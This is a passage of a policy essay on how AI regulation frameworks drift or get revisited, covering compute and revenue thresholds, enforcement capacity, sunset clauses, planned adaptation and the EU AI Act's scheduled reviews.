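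Since 2025, opponents of state AI laws have similarly moved between Congress, the White House, the courts and the Federal Trade Commission. Campaigners on the other side have moved from Congress to the states. Neither side has won outright, but the nuclear case suggests that many small decisions about licences or individual models could settle the framework in practice without a vote on it.

A framework can also change without anyone making a decision. In *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State* (2004), Jacob Hacker studied American social programmes that had survived most attempts to cut them, but that protected people less well than before because legislators had not updated them as jobs and families changed. Hacker called this policy drift. He expected it where a law is hard to amend and officials have little freedom to reinterpret it. Officials who do have that freedom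 may turn the law to new purposes, which he called conversion. Legislators who can add to a law but cannot remove the old parts put new rules on top, which he called layering.

Compute thresholds offer an example of each. The Commission's guidelines come close to conversion when they redefine who counts as a provider. American lawmakers used layering when they added revenue tests alongside the 10^26-operation threshold. The threshold in California's SB 53 is exposed to drift. If better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given capability every year, a capability that takes 2 × 10^26 operations today would take 10^26 after one year and 2.5 × 10^25 after three. New models with that capability would then fall below the threshold even though legislators had not voted to change it.

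A threshold based on revenue instead of compute would also drift. At 3 percent annual inflation, a fixed $500 million threshold would be worth about $370 million in today's money after ten years, so the law would gradually cover smaller companies.

Governments can deliberately produce the same effect by limiting budgets or not enforcing a rule. Suppose a thorough evaluation of a model takes two people three months. The 36 people in the AI Office's evaluation unit could complete 72 a year, more than enough for 50 models. A unit of ten could complete only 20, so most of the models would go unexamined each year even though the Act hadn't changed. Cole argues that enforcement can become so rare that it no longer makes sense to call a rule a rule, though he thinks no one can determine objectively when that happens.

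Drift and non-enforcement are also very hard to challenge. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the US Supreme Court held that judges should normally presume they cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce. The European Commission's wide discretion is a similar obstacle for a campaign group that wants it to act against a particular developer.

Legislatures therefore remain the right place for framework disputes, but giving them the power to decide is not enough, because legislators can settle a dispute by ignoring it, which leaves voters no recorded vote to judge them by. Several designs are meant to prevent this by requiring or encouraging legislators to return to the question.

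### Sunset clauses

A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Gersen (2007) points out in *Temporary Legislation* that temporary and permanent laws differ only in what happens if legislators do nothing. This difference can shift a great deal of power, because repealing a permanent federal law normally requires the House, the Senate and the president, while any one of the three can end a temporary law by refusing to renew it. In a First Congress debate on import duties, Elbridge Gerry warned that without an end date, the president or a single chamber could block repeal.

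Gersen also thinks that temporary laws improve decisions because legislators vote again when they know more. He recommends them especially for newly recognised risks, a description that fits frontier AI well. An early example is the US Constitution's two-year limit on army funding, which Alexander Hamilton defended because it would make Congress debate the army regularly and vote on it in public.

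Kysar (2011) doubts these advantages, arguing that sunset clauses seldom give lawmakers better information or more flexibility. The 2017 US tax cuts give her some support. Congress put end dates on many of them, which lowered the official ten-year cost from about $2.2 trillion to $1.5 trillion. Critics said this hid the real cost and expected a later Congress to extend the cuts. In 2025 Congress made most of the cuts for individuals permanent. The end dates did bring legislators back to the question, but they had served mainly to make the original bill look cheaper.

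Other sunset clauses have had different results. A federal ban on certain assault weapons lapsed in 2004 after ten years. Congress renewed most of the expiring surveillance powers in the USA PATRIOT Act in March 2006, after intense debate and a short extension.

Sponsors sometimes offer a sunset clause to win over opponents. Underhill and Ayres (2022), in *Sunsets Are for Suckers*, tested this tactic on 1,639 American adults. They randomly assigned each person a proposed law about drug overdoses or the health of people on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes. The law had a liberal, conservative or neutral slant, and it had no sunset clause, an ordinary one, or one that depended on an evaluation.

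In Underhill and Ayres's study, sunset clauses did not increase support overall. They made liberals more willing to support conservative laws but did not make conservatives more willing to support liberal ones. Participants were ordinary adults reading about health policy, so the result may not hold for legislators bargaining over AI. Underhill and Ayres cite earlier research suggesting that bills with sunset clauses are more likely to pass. Both findings could be true, since a legislator may accept a temporary law for reasons that do not concern the public, such as its official cost.

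The consequences of letting a law lapse may matter more than its expiry date. *The Pivotal Politics of Temporary Legislation* argues that renewal depends on the permanent policy that would apply after a lapse and whether key legislators find it acceptable. For example, Canadian banks would lose their legal authority to operate if Parliament let the Bank Act expire, so neither banks nor politicians can ignore the deadline. Parliament has used renewals of the Act to make major changes, including letting foreign banks open subsidiaries in 1980.

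A sunset clause on SB 53 alone would let opponents win by delaying, because developers would be free of their duties once the law lapsed. The June 2026 draft of the federal bill instead put the end date on its three-year ban on state laws, so the pressure to act before the deadline would have fallen on the industry.

Congress could put pressure on both sides by making federal duties and federal preemption expire together. If either side blocked renewal, campaigners would lose the national audit and developers would lose their protection against stricter state laws. Companies would still be unsure of the rules beyond the expiry date, and if Congress could not agree, it might extend both for a few months at a time.

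### Planned adaptation and experimentalist governance

McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010), in *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, looked for American programmes that avoid this all-or-nothing choice. A programme qualified if officials had committed in advance both to review a rule and to gather new evidence for the review. They examined 32 candidates in environmental, health and safety regulation and found that only five qualified.

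Their leading example is air quality. The Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency to review its limits on common pollutants every five years, with advice from an independent scientific committee. The agency has often missed the deadline, but it has cut the annual limit for fine particles substantially, from 15 micrograms per cubic metre to 12 in 2012 and to 9 in 2024.

The agency also changed what it measures. In 1971 it limited the total weight of particles in the air. In 1987 it switched to particles less than 10 micrometres across, and in 1997 it added limits for those below 2.5, which reach deeper into the lungs. It could do this because Congress had set the goal of protecting public health and let the agency choose the measure. In the AI Act, Parliament and the Council wrote the measure into the law, so the Commission probably cannot replace it. Air quality law already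 allows the kind of replaceable measures that Bommasani and colleagues recommended.

A legislature could use the same approach for AI. It could impose stricter duties on models that pose a serious risk to public safety, start with compute as the measure, and let an agency substitute a better one after each review. Opponents would fairly object that the choice between compute and revenue affects which companies face the duties, whereas fine particles are harmful whoever emits them. The legislature could partly answer this objection by ruling out certain measures or protecting companies below a certain size. IRGC's *Planning Adaptive Risk Regulation* (2018) reports on a conference that considered planned adaptation for self-driving cars, synthetic biology and precision medicine, so interest in the method extends beyond pollution.

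In *Learning from Difference* (2008), a study of EU policymaking, Charles Sabel and Jonathan Zeitlin described a more decentralised method, which they call experimentalist governance. Central and local authorities agree on broad goals and ways to measure progress. Local bodies choose how to pursue the goals, but must report their results and compare them with those of other bodies. The authorities then use these results to revise the goals, the measures and the procedure itself.

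The EU's code of practice has some of these features. Developers write their own safety frameworks under broad commitments, report to the AI Office and discuss problems in the Signatory Taskforce. But there is no regular process for using their experience to revise Article 51, and they do not have to compare results in public. Carey objects that the Act already leaves key decisions about what counts as systemic risk to private companies. That is a serious problem for an experimentalist reading of the code, because a company that helps define a risk has a reason to define it narrowly.

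American states come closer to Sabel and Zeitlin's local bodies. If California relied on published frameworks and Illinois on audits, Congress could set common goals, collect incident data from both, and decide after several years whether to require audits nationally. The states could continue the experiment under a federal floor but not under a ceiling. A good experiment would also require the states to differ more than they do now and to count incidents the same way, and no one is currently responsible for organising this.

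### How often scheduled reviews change anything

The AI Act relies mainly on a weaker device, a duty to review. As adopted in 2024, Article 112 requires the Commission to consider every year whether to change the lists of prohibited and high-risk uses. By August 2028, the Commission must evaluate whether the AI Office has enough powers and whether it needs more resources. By August 2029, and every four years after that, it must report on the Act as a whole. It must propose amendments if necessary, but Parliament and the Council need not adopt them, and the Act continues unchanged unless they do.

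The record of such reviews is poor. The Commission officially intends to evaluate all major EU legislation periodically, but Mastenbroek and van Voorst (2017) found that it evaluated only a minority of major regulations and directives. Mastenbroek, van Voorst and Meuwese, in *Closing the regulatory cycle?*, suggest that the Commission may avoid evaluating a law partly because an evaluation could lead to the law's repeal or to changes the Commission does not want.

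Van Golen and van Voorst (2017), in *Towards a Regulatory Cycle?*, examined whether the Commission used the evaluations it carried out. They collected 309 evaluations from 2000 to 2014 and 225 impact assessments for updates to existing laws from 2003 to 2014. An impact assessment predicts the effects of a proposed law, so an assessment of an update should draw on evidence about how the old law worked. Only 33 of the 225, about 15 percent, used an evaluation. Of the 309 evaluations, only about ten used an earlier impact assessment, for instance to check its predictions. Timing was crucial, because officials could hardly use an evaluation that was unfinished when they began to prepare the new law.

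Members of the European Parliament did little to make up for this. They referred to 16 percent of 220 evaluations in parliamentary questions, mostly to promote new topics rather than to hold the Commission to account.

These figures measure whether anyone used an evaluation, which is an easier test than whether it changed the law. They also mostly predate 2015, and the Commission has since put more emphasis on evaluating a law before revising it. *The (non-)use of ex post legislative evaluations by the European Commission* examined three high-quality evaluations and found that the Commission can act on an evaluation even when important political actors oppose its recommendations. Evaluations seemed easier to ignore when the public had little interest in the subject. AI models attract a great deal of interest, so the Commission may be more likely to act on the first full report on the AI Act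 than on most evaluations.

Reviews backed by a sunset have also had mixed results in the United States. Between 1976 and 1981, 36 states passed laws that required legislators to review agencies or let them expire. By 1990, according to a survey by the political scientist Richard Kearney, about a dozen states had repealed or suspended these laws, partly because the reviews took so much work. The Mercatus Center's *Sunset Legislation in the States* describes the reviews as useful to legislatures in bargaining with governors. Legislators may therefore value a review for the influence it gives them, even if the agency's rules barely change.

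Large changes are often made outside the scheduled reviews. Parliament and the Council amended the AI Act in July 2026, two years before the first of the major reports was due, because the deadline for high-risk systems was approaching. Similarly, the Commission published the required reports on the EU's data protection law in 2020 and 2024 without proposing changes to it, then proposed amendments in 2025 as part of a campaign to reduce burdens on business.

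The 2029 report is also awkwardly timed, because it is due in August, two months after the next European elections and shortly before a new Commission should take office. The new commissioners would probably need until 2030 to propose a different basis for regulating AI models. If Parliament and the Council took as long as they did with the original Act, the change would enter into force in about 2033.
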